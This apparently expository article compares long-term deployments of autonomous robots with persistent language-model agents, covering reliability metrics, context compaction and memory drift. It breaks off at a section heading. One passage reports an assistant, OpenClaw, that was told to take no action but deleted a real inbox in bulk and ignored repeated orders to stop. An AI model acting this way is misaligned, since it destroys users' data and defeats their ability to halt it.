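# Lessons from long-duration field deployments of autonomous robots for persistent AI agents

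## Long-duration deployments and how their reliability is measured

In a long-duration deployment, an autonomous robot does its job in a working office, hospital or warehouse for weeks, months or years without engineers at its side. Roboticists use the term "long-term autonomy" for the ability to operate this long without expert help in surroundings that change. The minimum duration is a convention, and *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) set it at multiple weeks of continuous running for an indoor service robot. By then NASA's Opportunity rover had worked on Mars for over ten years, and wave gliders, small ocean-going robots, could monitor stretches of sea for months. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018) sorts such robots into six domains: space, marine, air, field, road and service.

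Some software now runs for comparable periods. A persistent agent is a language-model system that acts over days or longer and carries stored information between sessions. It might manage someone's email or maintain a company's code. Robots make a useful comparison because they have already spent long periods among people who were busy with other things, and their operators kept logs. In *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments*, Biswas and Veloso (2013) published records of 1,082 outings by university office robots, with more than 10 million laser scans. Both kinds of system also act on a stored picture of their world, which can go wrong while the system keeps running.

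### Why a short test can miss a later failure

In 2019 the roboticist David Porfirio put two small humanoid robots at the front desk of a university building for about a month to answer questions about parking and directions. A few weeks in, a rare software fault began to freeze the conversation while the robot's arms kept moving. Helpers nearby could usually reset it quickly. One day the main helper left for a meeting when nobody else was free, and returned to find the conversation frozen and the robot's joints overheating. The team needed several more days with the sensor logs to find the cause (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026, *Designing for Robot Wranglers*).

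If a fault occurs at random, on average once in 200 hours of running, the chance of seeing it in a one-hour test is 1 − e^(−1/200), or about 0.5%, so such a test would probably have passed. Over three months at 40 hours a week, or roughly 520 hours, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−520/200), or about 93%.

Other faults build up over time. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) ran a four-legged inspection robot for 49 days at a test facility and found a software bug that appeared only after long operation, once heat had slowed the processor. Tommoro Robotics (2026) points out in *Habilis-β* that robot arms are usually tested from a carefully prepared scene on each attempt. In real work, each cycle starts from whatever the previous one left behind, so small errors add up.

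The same thing can happen to an agent in an afternoon. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had tested OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, on a toy inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until told, and it complied. On Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued despite several typed orders to stop, until Yue ran to the computer. In posts that Willison (2026) quoted on a weblog, Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which replaces an agent's long working record with a shorter summary, and that the instruction was lost in the process. Yue also called the episode a "rookie mistake", 404 Media reported in *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. If Yue's diagnosis is right, the test missed the failure because the toy inbox was too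 small to trigger compaction.

### What changes during a long run

The surroundings, hardware, software or model, stored memory, and people can all change between the first day of a deployment and the hundredth.

A robot's surroundings change, partly with the seasons. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports on a walking robot used in forests in Finland, Britain and Switzerland. Its legs seemed adequate where undergrowth was sparse, but the team concluded that it needed longer legs and different feet for damp, cluttered places, especially mixed forest in summer.

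Hardware wears out over long deployments. *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) describes an android that said goodbye to visitors at an Expo 2025 pavilion in Osaka for about six months. Near the end, its batteries no longer lasted a full day, so the operators switched to an external power supply for the last two weeks.

Software changes are often deliberate, but their effects can still be unpredictable. Many agents allow one language model to be swapped for another, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common practice. An agent can therefore have the same name, instructions and files in March as in January but run on a different model.

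Stored memory changes through use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple request to another program, saves it as a procedure, and repeats it from then on.

People come and go during a long deployment, and those who stay behave differently over time. *Faulty Coffees* (2026) describes a robot barista whose coffee machine broke down in the second week, when one staff member was setting up the system for the first time and did not know what to do. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) warns that users' engagement changes as a robot's novelty fades.

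Keeping the five separate matters most when something breaks. If an operator changes the model in the same week that a new team starts using the agent, they will have trouble telling which change caused a drop in performance.

### How a mobile robot finds its way

Most indoor robots rely on some version of the approach Hawes and colleagues describe, which starts with a map. Before deployment, engineers drive the robot around the building while a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and other surfaces, and software combines the readings into a fixed floor plan.

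Localisation means estimating where the robot is on that map. The robot makes a first guess by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip, and the error grows with every metre. The software therefore keeps many candidate positions. For each, it calculates what the laser should measure from there, compares that with the actual reading, and drops the candidates that fit badly. This method, Monte Carlo localisation, still works when a good deal of the furniture has moved, because it can still match the walls.

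Engineers mark named points on the floor plan, such as the two sides of a door or a spot beside a desk, and connect them into a network. They can also mark areas as off limits. A route planner picks a path through the network, and a second planner adjusts the robot's speed and turning from moment to moment to avoid obstacles such as people and chairs.

The charging dock supplies power and also corrects the robot's position estimate. The dock's position is known exactly, so the software resets the estimate each time the robot docks, and localisation error can build up only between charges. The dock thus serves as a reference check, meaning a comparison of the system's state or output with something the system cannot alter. Failing to reach the dock is serious, since a robot that gets stuck on the way back eventually runs out of battery.

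### How a persistent agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The agent is the program that calls it. Tirmazi and colleagues explain the design using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an example, and most popular agents work similarly. The program sends the model a block of standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's message. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation record and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

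In one example, a user asks for an error in a file to be fixed. The first call to the model leads the program to open the file, the second to change a line, and the third to run the tests, whose very long output makes the record too big. A model accepts only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its reasoning tends to get worse well before that limit. So the program compacts the record, typically when it passes a set threshold such as 95% of the window. Some programs just drop old material, but most ask the model for a summary. If that summary leaves out the details of the failed tests, the agent may never finish the repair.

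*RECAP* (2026) gives the wording of one such request. It asks for a "handoff summary" for another agent that will take over, covering progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps. The program then keeps the original task, the summary and the most recent step, and removes the rest from the model's context. The choice of what to keep word for word matters because a condition that the user adds halfway through a conversation is in the part that the summary replaces.

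Each compaction after the first summarizes text that already contains the previous summary. Summarizing the full history each time would avoid this, but according to Tirmazi and colleagues, one fresh summary of a long coding session costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents often keep the full transcript on disk but do not work from it.

There is also a mathematical limit on how short a useful summary can be. Tirmazi and colleagues treat compaction as a message from a writer to a reader. The writer sees the whole history and may send at most B bits, but doesn't know what the reader will be asked. The reader must then answer a question from the message alone. The smallest B that keeps the error below a chosen level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity. For some sets of questions that number is large, so no short summary will be enough, however capable the model that writes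 it.

Stored memory survives between sessions. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a repository outside the model, from which the program fetches whatever seems relevant to the current step. OpenClaw's version is a set of plain text files that the agent writes and the program loads into later sessions, as codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*, explains; the program also lets the agent save important material just before a compaction. An outdated entry can still match a search, and Luo and colleagues note that such knowledge often fails without any obvious sign. This basic design has no equivalent of the charging dock, though the transcript on disk could serve as a reference check if someone built the comparison.

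### Drift, degradation, intervention and recovery

Drift is gradual, unintended change in behaviour or performance, measured against a stated reference. Memory drift is the gradual departure of an agent's stored information from the facts or instructions it came from. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes measuring it by converting the current memory and a trusted record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between the two. The method is convenient but rather crude, because "delete after approval" and "delete without approval" may well be close together despite their conflicting instructions.

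Degradation is a fall in performance. It can be gradual, as with Yui's batteries, or instant and without drift, as when a robot's cable snaps. Drift can also be harmless, as when an agent's reports get a little longer each week but stay accurate.

An intervention is a human action that the system needed to keep working correctly. Teams count interventions differently. Staniaszek and colleagues logged and graded every change a person made to the system's state. Minor interventions covered normal use and failures that did not affect the robot's functions, serious ones included restarting a small part of the software, and fatal ones meant restarting all of it or the hardware. Tommoro Robotics also counts it as an intervention when a task cycle exceeds its time limit, because a reset follows. Porfirio and colleagues separate intervening from troubleshooting, which means finding and fixing the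 cause. For example, resetting the help-desk robot got it talking again but did not fix the bug.

A recovery is an action the system itself takes to try to get out of a failure, including asking bystanders for help. Hawes and colleagues counted a recovery as successful only if no new failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. Without such a rule, a robot that repeatedly freed itself and jammed again ten seconds later could record a success each time.

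### Four measures and how they mislead

A hypothetical robot is allowed to operate 45 hours a week, from 08:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. In one week it spends 20 hours on tasks, covers 12 km and needs three interventions. Twice it gets stuck and asks for a push, which a receptionist gives. At noon on Thursday, an engineer notices a fault that the robot has not reported and restarts the software.

| Measure | What it records | This robot's week |
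|---|---|---|
| Total system lifetime (TSL) | Time the system stays available until an unrecoverable failure or an unrequested expert intervention | Monday 08:00 to Thursday 12:00: 3 days 4 hours |
| Autonomy percentage (A%) | Share of the permitted operating time spent actively doing tasks | 20 ÷ 45 = 44% |
| Mean distance between interventions | Distance ÷ number of interventions | 12 km ÷ 3 = 4 km |
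| Mean time between interventions | Time ÷ number of interventions | 20 active hours ÷ 3 = 6 hours 40 minutes |

TSL is the easiest measure to inflate. A robot that sat on its dock all week would reach a TSL of seven days, which is why Hawes and colleagues introduced A%. Help that the robot asks for does not end a TSL run either, so the receptionist's two pushes do not affect the figure. *Sobi* (2021), on a patrolling service robot, reports the four interventions that determined its TSL values separately from nine cases of requested remote access.

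A% increases with the time a robot spends on its tasks, so the invented robot would score higher if it took twice as long over every round. The score also depends on the permitted hours. Sobi's 69% is based on an eight-hour day, and the invented robot would drop from 44% to 12% if its owners let it run around the clock. Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that neither TSL nor A% measures the quality of the service.

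Distance-based reliability measures should count only the distance a robot drives itself. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) separates autonomous from manual distance before calculating reliability. If a person had steered the hypothetical robot for 6 of its 12 km, the correct figure would be 2 km. Distance-based measures also give a metre of empty corridor the same weight as a metre of crowded lobby, and they don't apply to fixed arms or software agents.

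Mean time between interventions depends on whether it is calculated from calendar time or mission time. In a second deployment, 35 days inside the JET fusion reactor hall in Oxfordshire, Staniaszek and colleagues reported a mean of 140 hours, which is 840 calendar hours divided by six interventions, excluding ten minor ones. The robot's missions took up only 19.5 of the 840 hours, so the mean in mission time is 3 hours 15 minutes. Using calendar time makes a robot that mostly waits look more reliable, though waiting also carried risk: the fatal interventions followed from a fault that could appear when operators reconnected to the system. A mean also doesn't show how interventions are distributed over time. In the earlier 49-day run they tended to cluster, and the robot once went 14 days without a serious or fatal one.

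Measured reliability also depends on how cautious the people nearby are. California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, or each time the car left autonomous mode. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in rules it adopted in April 2026. The count included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company with careful test drivers could look worse than one whose drivers waited longer to act. The new reports cover system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

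Disengagements, like all four measures in the table, were a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to log and stands in for the result people want. The practical remedy is to keep a record of each event as well as the averages. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to plan from the outset to log each missed docking and network drop, and how long recovery took. That log lets anyone who distrusts a published figure recalculate it under a different definition.

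## CoBots: delivery and escort robots in university offices, 2011 to 2014

The CoBots ("Collaborative Robots") worked in the offices of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Each had wheels that let it move in any direction, a laptop and a basket, but no arms. The team wanted to show that such robots could keep track of their position over more than 1,000 km in ordinary buildings, a goal it called the "1,000-km Challenge". Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km Challenge*, report that four CoBots covered 1,006.1 km between 17 May 2011 and 18 November 2014, in 1,279.5 hours and 3,199 deployments. The robots drove on 12 floors of three buildings, one of them at New York University. The researchers published the sensor logs along with their results, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

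Occupants booked the robots on a website, on a touchscreen or by speaking to them. The robots carried objects between offices, delivered messages and escorted visitors. Veloso (2017) also mentions in *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* that the robots collected mail for the central office and handed out sweets at Halloween. When nobody had booked a robot, it drove to randomly chosen places, so part of the 1,006 km was of no direct use to the occupants.

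A deployment here means a single outing, which on average lasted 24 minutes and covered 314 m. The STRANDS project, by contrast, aimed for weeks of continuous running. A person had to unplug the charger by hand before a robot could leave, which Biswas and Veloso in 2013 called the bottleneck in deploying the robots. Short outings limit problems that develop slowly. Each outing began with a fresh starting position, so position errors could not carry over from one to the next.

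### A map of permanent walls only

The CoBots' maps were lists of straight lines that the team took from the architects' blueprints, and they left out tables, chairs and anything else likely to move. Another common type of robot map divides the floor into small cells and marks each one as free or occupied, so a chair that is there on the day of mapping goes on the map. The line maps were also much smaller. The map of one 60 by 112 m floor took up 67 kilobytes, while a grid of 1 cm cells would need about 255 megabytes.

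The CoBots' maps left out furniture mainly because it was moved so often. In a café or an atrium, an updated map would be wrong again the next day. Biswas and Veloso (2017), in *Episodic non-Markov localization*, accept that re-mapping works where changes are rare, and that a robot that visits often enough can learn any pattern in the changes. But some changes happen only once, such as their example of a crane that came into an atrium for a skylight repair.

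The walls-only map of the New York floor lacked the cubicle walls, and 44% of the robots' readings there came from stationary objects missing from the map. In *Curating Long-Term Vector Maps*, Nashed and Biswas (2020) later developed a procedure that builds and updates the permanent map from observations over many deployments.

The CoBots did not change their maps while driving, so confusion on one day could not damage the map for the next. A persistent agent that rewrites its own memory files lacks this protection unless part of its memory is read-only to it.

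### Two ways of dealing with furniture

Until January 2014 the robots used Corrective Gradient Refinement, a variant of Monte Carlo localisation. Before dropping candidate positions that fit the laser scan badly, the software moves each one in the direction that improves the fit, then chooses between the old and new versions according to how well each fits. In a corridor, the two walls determine the robot's sideways position and heading, so the candidates bunch together across the corridor but stay spread out along it, where its position is less certain. On a 374 m test route, Biswas and Veloso got smaller average errors with 20 candidates using this method than with 200 using ordinary Monte Carlo localisation.

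The software discarded laser points that it could not match to a wall. This stopped most chairs from causing errors, but in a room full of chairs it left few points for estimating the robot's position. The software also made some wrong matches. During an open house, CoBot 2 crossed a bridge with glass walls that its sensors could not detect. Its wheels had slipped, so its estimate of how far along the bridge it was had become uncertain. The software mistook a crowd of visitors at the far end for a flat surface, matched it to a real wall on the map and computed the wrong position. According to that position, a corridor should have opened sooner than it did, and the robot stopped when it detected a wall in the way.

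From February 2014 the robots used Episodic Non-Markov Localization, which sorts laser readings into three classes. A reading close enough to a mapped wall is a long-term feature. A reading that matches no wall, but matches something the robot detected from another recent position, is a short-term feature, such as a chair. Any other reading is a dynamic feature, usually a person, and the software uses it only to avoid collisions.

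The software accepts a reading as "close enough" to the wall it should have come from if exp(−d²/Σ) is above 0.09, where d is the distance between the reading and the wall and Σ stands for the sensor's noise. The team measured Σ as 0.0025 m² for the laser, so the limit is about 8 cm.

The software then looks for the path that best agrees with the wheel readings, places the long-term features on the walls, and puts repeated sightings of the same chair in the same spot. Sightings of an unmapped chair show how far the robot has moved between them, though not where it is in the building. This helps until a wall comes back into view. When the robot no longer sees any of the unmapped objects it saw before, for instance after going through a doorway, the software ends the "episode" and drops the old history, so it doesn't matter if someone has moved the chair by the next day.

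### How often operators had to intervene

Of the 3,199 deployments, 3,003 needed no intervention and the other 196 needed one to three. Biswas and Veloso counted an intervention only when an operator had to reset the robot's position estimate. The figures exclude robots stuck behind obstacles or waiting at lifts, so they measure the reliability of localisation, not of the whole service.

More than 80% of the interventions came within the first 0.5 km. The researchers attributed this largely to operators entering the wrong starting position. Second interventions also tended to follow soon after the first, probably because operators found it hard to enter the right position even while correcting the problem. This explanation is plausible, but the percentage does not prove it, because most outings were short anyway. If outing lengths were exponentially distributed with a mean of 314 m, about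 80% of all driving (1 − e^(−0.5/0.314)) would have taken place in the first 0.5 km of an outing. Interventions spread evenly over the distance driven would then produce nearly the same figure.

With the new method, the mean distance between interventions rose from 4.79 to 8.13 km. In the table, GHC stands for the Gates Hillman Center and NSH for Newell-Simon Hall, and the number after each abbreviation is the floor. Veloso gives the distances for NSH4, and Biswas and Veloso give the other figures.

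| Floor | Readings that matched the permanent map | Km between interventions, old method | Km between interventions, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHC4 | 12.0% | 0.62 | 4.42 |
| GHC5 | 64.2% | 1.23 | 9.49 |
| GHC6 | 69.6% | 8.61 | 9.48 |
| GHC7 | 73.1% | 5.58 | 9.02 |
| GHC8 | 70.5% | 6.04 | 19.36 |
| GHC9 | 67.2% | 5.33 | 20.05 |
| NSH4 | 67.4% | 0.56 | 2.65 |
| All | | 4.79 | 8.13 |

The distance rose sevenfold on GHC4, where large lounge chairs in an atrium hide the walls and a method that makes use of chairs should help most. But something besides the localisation method may well have helped. The figures compare two periods, and nobody assigned outings to the two methods at random. By 2014 the operators had more experience, and the robots had been downloading the latest version of their software every night. The distance also more than tripled on GHC8 and GHC9, although the walls were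 about as visible there as on GHC6, where it hardly changed.

Some of the counts are also very small. On GHC4, the robots drove only 6.4 km with the old method, which implies about ten interventions, and 88.1 km with the new one, which implies about 20. However, the overall averages may understate the improvement, because two difficult floors, GHC4 and GHC5, made up 17% of the distance driven with the new method and only 3% with the old.

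Biswas and Veloso ran a fairer test by comparing different methods on the same recordings, which came from a robot that made 12 trips around a car park in Freiburg in one day while cars came and went. The new method had a mean squared error of 0.03 m², against 0.10 m² for ordinary Monte Carlo localisation with a fixed map. This is better evidence that unmapped objects are worth using, though the test did not include the CoBots' own earlier method.

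The published averages also do not match the published counts. Of the 196 deployments with interventions, 176 had one, 14 had two and six had three, which makes 222 interventions in total. Dividing 1,006.1 km by 222 gives 4.53 km per intervention, but the overall mean should lie between the two methods' averages of 4.79 and 8.13 km. Those averages imply about 67 interventions over the old method's 320.9 km and about 84 over the remaining 685 km, or roughly 150 in total. The comparison of the two methods leaves out some floors, but those account for only 22 interventions. Biswas and Veloso do not explain the difference, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

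In the logs up to January 2013, Biswas and Veloso also found that the robots' localization errors clustered in a few places. In the worst area of GHC7, the robots needed a reset on 10 of 263 visits, or 3.8%. They found no link between errors and route length, which suggests that the errors came from difficult spots in the building rather than from drift that builds up with distance.

### Two accuracy checks that disagree

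Interventions reveal only errors large enough to leave a robot badly lost. To measure smaller errors, Biswas and Veloso compared the robots' position estimates with two references.

One check, scan matching, used 167 places, such as corridor junctions, where the shape of the walls is enough to determine the position. The software searched the logs for moments when a robot's estimated position was near one of these places. It then tried the scan from that moment at every position in a 2 by 2 m square, in steps of 2 cm, and at every angle, in steps of 5 degrees. That makes about 720,000 combinations, too many to try while driving. The best-fitting combination served as the true position.

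For the other check, the team put 46 markers on the ceilings of the Gates Hillman Center, each with its own pattern of reflective dots, and measured their locations by hand. CoBots 2 and 3 carried a sensor that recognised the patterns and measured each marker's position relative to the robot.

On GHC7, scan matching gave a mean error of 0.132 m and the ceiling markers gave 0.368 m. On all six floors where the team used both checks, the error from the markers was 2 to 3.5 times as large as the error from scan matching.

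The ceiling markers probably make the error look larger than it was. Biswas and Veloso acknowledge that the hand measurements were imperfect, the sensor tilted whenever a robot sped up or slowed down, and its readings arrived late. The readings came five times a second, and a robot moving at its normal speed of 0.75 m/s travels 15 cm between them.

Scan matching probably overstates how accurately the robots localise. It relies on the same map as the localisation it is supposed to test, so a mistake in the map can affect both. It runs only when a robot's own estimate places it near a junction, where localisation is easiest, and it searches only about a metre in each direction, so it can't measure how far off a badly lost robot is. A similar problem would arise if someone checked an agent's work with a second copy of the same model and gave it the same notes.

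The true error is therefore probably between the two figures. Either error is small enough for a robot to stop outside the right office, but the difference would matter to anyone choosing an alarm threshold. Trekel, Wiesmann and colleagues (2025) improved on the markers in *Benchmark for Evaluating Long-Term Localization in Indoor Environments* by placing them densely on the ceiling of every room and reading them with an extra camera.

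### How the team found out about problems

Nobody followed the robots around, so the team relied on messages and logs. A blocked robot emailed the developers its estimated position, its task status and the reason it had stopped. The developers could then inspect the robot remotely and send it commands. CoBot 4 sent one of these emails after waiting at the lifts for more than five minutes without help.

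A robot once reported that it was stuck. An occupant had blocked the corridor with cardboard boxes, and the team responded by lowering the robots' speed limit outside that office to reduce the noise. The logs recorded motor commands, laser scans and operator interventions, but not whether the robots bothered anyone, so the team learned of the problem when the boxes stopped a robot.

The robots also damaged the carpets. Their localisation was so accurate that they wore tracks into the floor of several hallways by repeatedly following exactly the same line. No one could have foreseen this damage from the accuracy figures.

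Every night at four o'clock, each robot compressed its logs, which grew by more than a gigabyte per hour of driving, and sent them to a central server. It deleted its own copies only if the transfer succeeded. At five, the server calculated the distance of each outing, plotted the route, ran both accuracy checks, extracted the time and place of every intervention, and emailed a summary to the developer. Because the summary came every day, its absence could also be a sign of trouble, unlike the absence of an email that a robot sends only when it is stuck. If a poor wireless connection disrupted the transfer, the robot saved an error log on its own disk, and somebody had to look for it there.

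In their 2013 paper, Biswas and Veloso report that all but one of the unexpected failures ended with the robot stopping safely and sending an email. For example, direct sunlight made the sensors return invalid readings. The software treated these as an obstacle immediately in front of the robot, so the robot waited.

The exception was a laser scanner on CoBot 1 that broke and reported the maximum distance in every direction. These readings looked valid and indicated that the way was clear. The robot hit the corner of a wall before a bystander pressed the emergency stop. One start-up check tested whether each sensor was sending data at the expected rate, but a laser with this fault could pass it. After the accident, the team began working on ways to detect such faults by comparing several sensors. The accident is hard to reconcile with Carnegie Mellon University's announcement when the robots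 reached 1,000 km, which quotes Veloso as saying that they "never ran into a wall".

The emails and the synopsis went to the developers, but people waiting for a delivery may also have questions. Veloso has worked on robots that turn their own records into spoken or written explanations, and gives "Why are you late?" as an example of a question users might ask. Errors in the records would carry over into these explanations. On the glass bridge, for example, CoBot 2 would have included the wrong position when describing its route.

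### Asking for help as part of the plan

CoBots had no arms, so they could not press lift buttons. In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) proposed that robots should overcome such limits with help from the people they serve. The team later called this "symbiotic autonomy". Asking for help became a normal step in a CoBot's plan, like driving down a corridor. At the lift, the robot asked someone to press the call button and hold the doors. Once inside, it asked someone to select the right floor and then to hold the doors again while it got out. The approach assumes that people can easily fulfil such requests.

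Helping the robot with the lift is easy for someone who is taking it anyway, but sometimes nobody is there. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, worked out what the robot should do then. It first waits at the lift for a limited time. If no help comes, it estimates the burden of fetching someone from each office and goes to the office with the lowest estimate. The estimate accounts for the robot's own travel, the chance that the person is in and not busy, how far that person would have to walk, and how recently and how often the robot has already asked them. It also includes a penalty for the chance that the helper reaches the lift and finds somebody else there who could have pressed the button.

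These costs come from a survey of 50 people. When someone might be at the lift, 60% of answers favoured trying there before asking in an office. Most participants would walk up to 15 m to help, and 17.4% would come from anywhere in the building. 69% were willing to help again within eight hours if nobody else was at the lift, compared with 47% if someone had turned up and made their trip unnecessary. But the participants were judging imaginary situations on a floor plan, and people who have a robot at their office door every week may become less patient.

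Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues point out in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* that a robot may annoy people if it asks for help too often and may not finish its tasks if it asks too rarely.

The 222 interventions do not include this help, although the robots could not have changed floors without it. A delivery logged as needing no intervention may have depended on two or three people who happened to be at the lift.

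## STRANDS: a patrol robot in a security firm's offices

While the CoBots made thousands of short outings, STRANDS, an EU-funded project led by the University of Birmingham, tried to keep a single robot running for months. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, most robots treated moving people and rearranged furniture as faulty readings, and the errors built up until many stopped within a few hours. A robot that learned how its surroundings change should last longer, so the project aimed for at least 120 days of running by the time it ended.

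The researchers tested their robots in a Vienna care home and at Challenge House in Tewkesbury, England, where the security company G4S has offices. The Tewkesbury robot, Bob, was a SCITOS A5, a commercial wheeled robot that runs for up to 12 hours on a charge and docks by itself. Bob had a laser scanner in its base and two depth cameras, one at chest height to detect obstacles and one above its head that could turn. Quartz put the price of Bob's counterpart in Vienna at about €30,000.

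Project leader Nick Hawes said in an announcement by G4S (2014) that robots were not yet good at handling objects, but Bob was good at driving around and monitoring things, which suited a watchman's job. Bob checked whether fire doors were closed and fire extinguishers were in place. It also built a 3D map about 30 or 40 times a day so that it could later detect changes such as a rearranged desk. According to Quartz, the staff wished it good morning and gave it a badge identifying it as a trainee security guard.

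### From seven days to 28

Hawes and colleagues report four deployments, one at each site in 2014 and again in 2015.

| | Care home 2014 | G4S 2014 | Care home 2015 | G4S 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run (maximum TSL) | 7 d 3 h | 6 d 19 h | 15 d 6 h | 28 d 0 h |
| Total of all runs | 20 d 19 h | 21 d 0 h | 27 d 8 h | 35 d 3 h |
| Number of runs | 18 | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Autonomy percentage (A%) | 38.8% | 18.3% | 53.5% | 51.1% |
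| Tasks completed | 1,985 | 963 | 865 | 4,631 |
| Distance | 27.94 km | 20.64 km | 23.41 km | 44.25 km |

The team had hoped for runs of 15 days in 2014 and 30 days in 2015. Most of the 2014 failures came from the team's early software, which crashed or froze when two parts waited for each other. Hawes told Quartz that the first trial had needed more expert input than the team wanted. For 2015 the team made the software more robust, and the average run at G4S rose from 28 hours to more than 17 days. An average of two runs is unreliable, but the care home's average also rose, from 28 hours to five and a half days.

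The task counts are harder to compare because checking a door takes a moment, while offering information to passers-by can take tens of minutes with hardly any driving.

The 28 days also include a lot of idle time. Duckworth, Gatsoulis and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Learning of Qualitative Motion Behaviours by a Mobile Robot* that Bob worked from nine to five on weekdays and stayed on its dock at weekends and on public holidays. Four weeks therefore contain at most 160 working hours. The deployment's A% was 51.1%, so if the run was typical, Bob spent about 82 of those hours on tasks.

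### What ended the runs

Seven runs across both sites ended in 2015. A decorator ended one by switching the robot off. Bugs in the project's own software ended two, and faults in other software or hardware ended the remaining four. Hawes and colleagues give USB drivers, power cables and network problems as examples of these faults. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, which a firmware update later fixed.

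Most of these runs ended abruptly. The project had started from the idea that accumulating errors stop robots, but causes such as a loose cable or a decorator were more likely to end a run. This is only weak evidence that drift was not a danger, because the robots had defences against it. The evidence also covers only problems serious enough to end a run, so Bob's TSL would have kept rising even if the robot had slowly become worse at recognising an open fire door.

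Hawes and colleagues acknowledge that their robots could not cope with sudden hardware failures, such as a broken computer part or a subtle network fault. For later work, they suggest investigating spare components that could take over when one fails.

### Defences against crashes and drift

As a first defence against failures, the team required each component to check that the others it needed were running and to handle its own errors before they spread. A server also repeatedly tested the components, individually and together, on recorded data and in simulation. The resulting software, the STRANDS Core System, ran in both the offices and the care home.

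The robot's software components are separate programs that send each other messages. If one crashes, the system restarts it. A program can also hang, meaning it keeps running but stops producing output, so a monitor tracks how often messages arrive and restarts any component whose rate drops too low. Like the CoBots' start-up test, this check would miss a broken laser that sends wrong readings on time.

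Most components run only when the robot needs them, which saves power and leaves fewer opportunities for errors.

The next defence is a time limit on every task. A task such as checking a fire door has a place, a period in which the robot should do it, and a maximum duration. If the task fails or takes too long, the software stops or restarts the behaviour, so one door check cannot delay the rest of the day's tasks. Charging, database backups and overnight learning are also tasks, so the scheduler can plan them together with the patrols and make sure the robot gets back to its charger.

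The robot also stays on its mapped routes and out of the no-go zones so that it can get back. Hawes and colleagues found that navigation largely determined how long a robot could run.

Bob's position estimate was reset at the charging dock, so it could drift for no longer than one battery charge, or about 12 hours, even in a 28-day run. The building's walls limited the error between resets. But the reset corrects only the position, so it would not fix a poorly learned model of the office. It also depends on nobody moving the dock.

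### How 2,288 recovery attempts went

When the robot fails to get from one point to the next, the software tries a list of recovery actions until one succeeds or the list runs out. If the robot can't find a clear path, it may only need to erase temporary obstacles from its map, such as a person who has since walked away. If that doesn't help, it turns its upper camera around and reverses the way it came. It can also ask people for help, on its screen and aloud. After something presses the bumper, it can only ask for help, because a hardware switch cuts off the drive and somebody has to push the robot clear.

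Hawes and colleagues counted the attempts in both 2015 deployments.

| Problem | What the robot did | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Asked for a push until it got one | 177 | 148 | 54% |
| No path, or failed to follow it | Waited and retried, reversed, or asked for help | 707 | 993 | 42% |
| Stuck on carpet | Commanded higher speeds from the motors | 16 | 247 | 6% |
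| All | | 900 | 1,388 | 39% |

The overall rate of 39% is the share of attempts that succeeded. One incident could include several failed attempts before a successful one, so the robot did not necessarily stay stuck in 61% of incidents. The count also includes attempts made after the scheduler gave up on one task and tried to send the robot to another. On average, about one and a half attempts failed for each one that succeeded. On carpet, more than 15 failed for each success, so commanding higher speeds rarely worked there.

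The two robots drove 67.66 km in these deployments, averaging one recovery attempt every 30 metres, yet only seven runs ended. The 28-day record alone gives little indication of how often the robot had trouble, because neither a successful retry nor a push from a passer-by interrupts TSL. A% might not reveal the problem either, if the time a robot spends freeing itself on the way to a task counts as time on the task.

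Retries can hide a decline in a robot's ability to free itself. Suppose a robot may try up to 20 times, and each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success. It will almost always get free, after an average of two and a half attempts. If the chance per attempt drops to 20%, it still gets free about 99% of the time (1 − 0.8^20), but needs about five attempts, twice as many as before. Real attempts are not independent, and a robot on thick carpet may fail all 20, but operators would still notice a problem earlier by counting attempts than by counting final failures.

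The same applies to automatic restarts of crashed programs, and to a persistent agent that retries a request to another program until it gets an answer. In each case, someone has to log the attempts and look at the trend. Hawes and colleagues published only totals for 2015, so you can't tell from their table whether the robots got stuck more or less often over the weeks.

The STRANDS team published a map of the successful recoveries at G4S, showing that most happened near doors and desks. They argue that recoveries contributed greatly to the long runs, since any of these incidents could have ended a run. Some would probably have resolved themselves when a person moved out of the way, but even a small share of the 900 incidents is far more than seven.

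### Learning which routes fail

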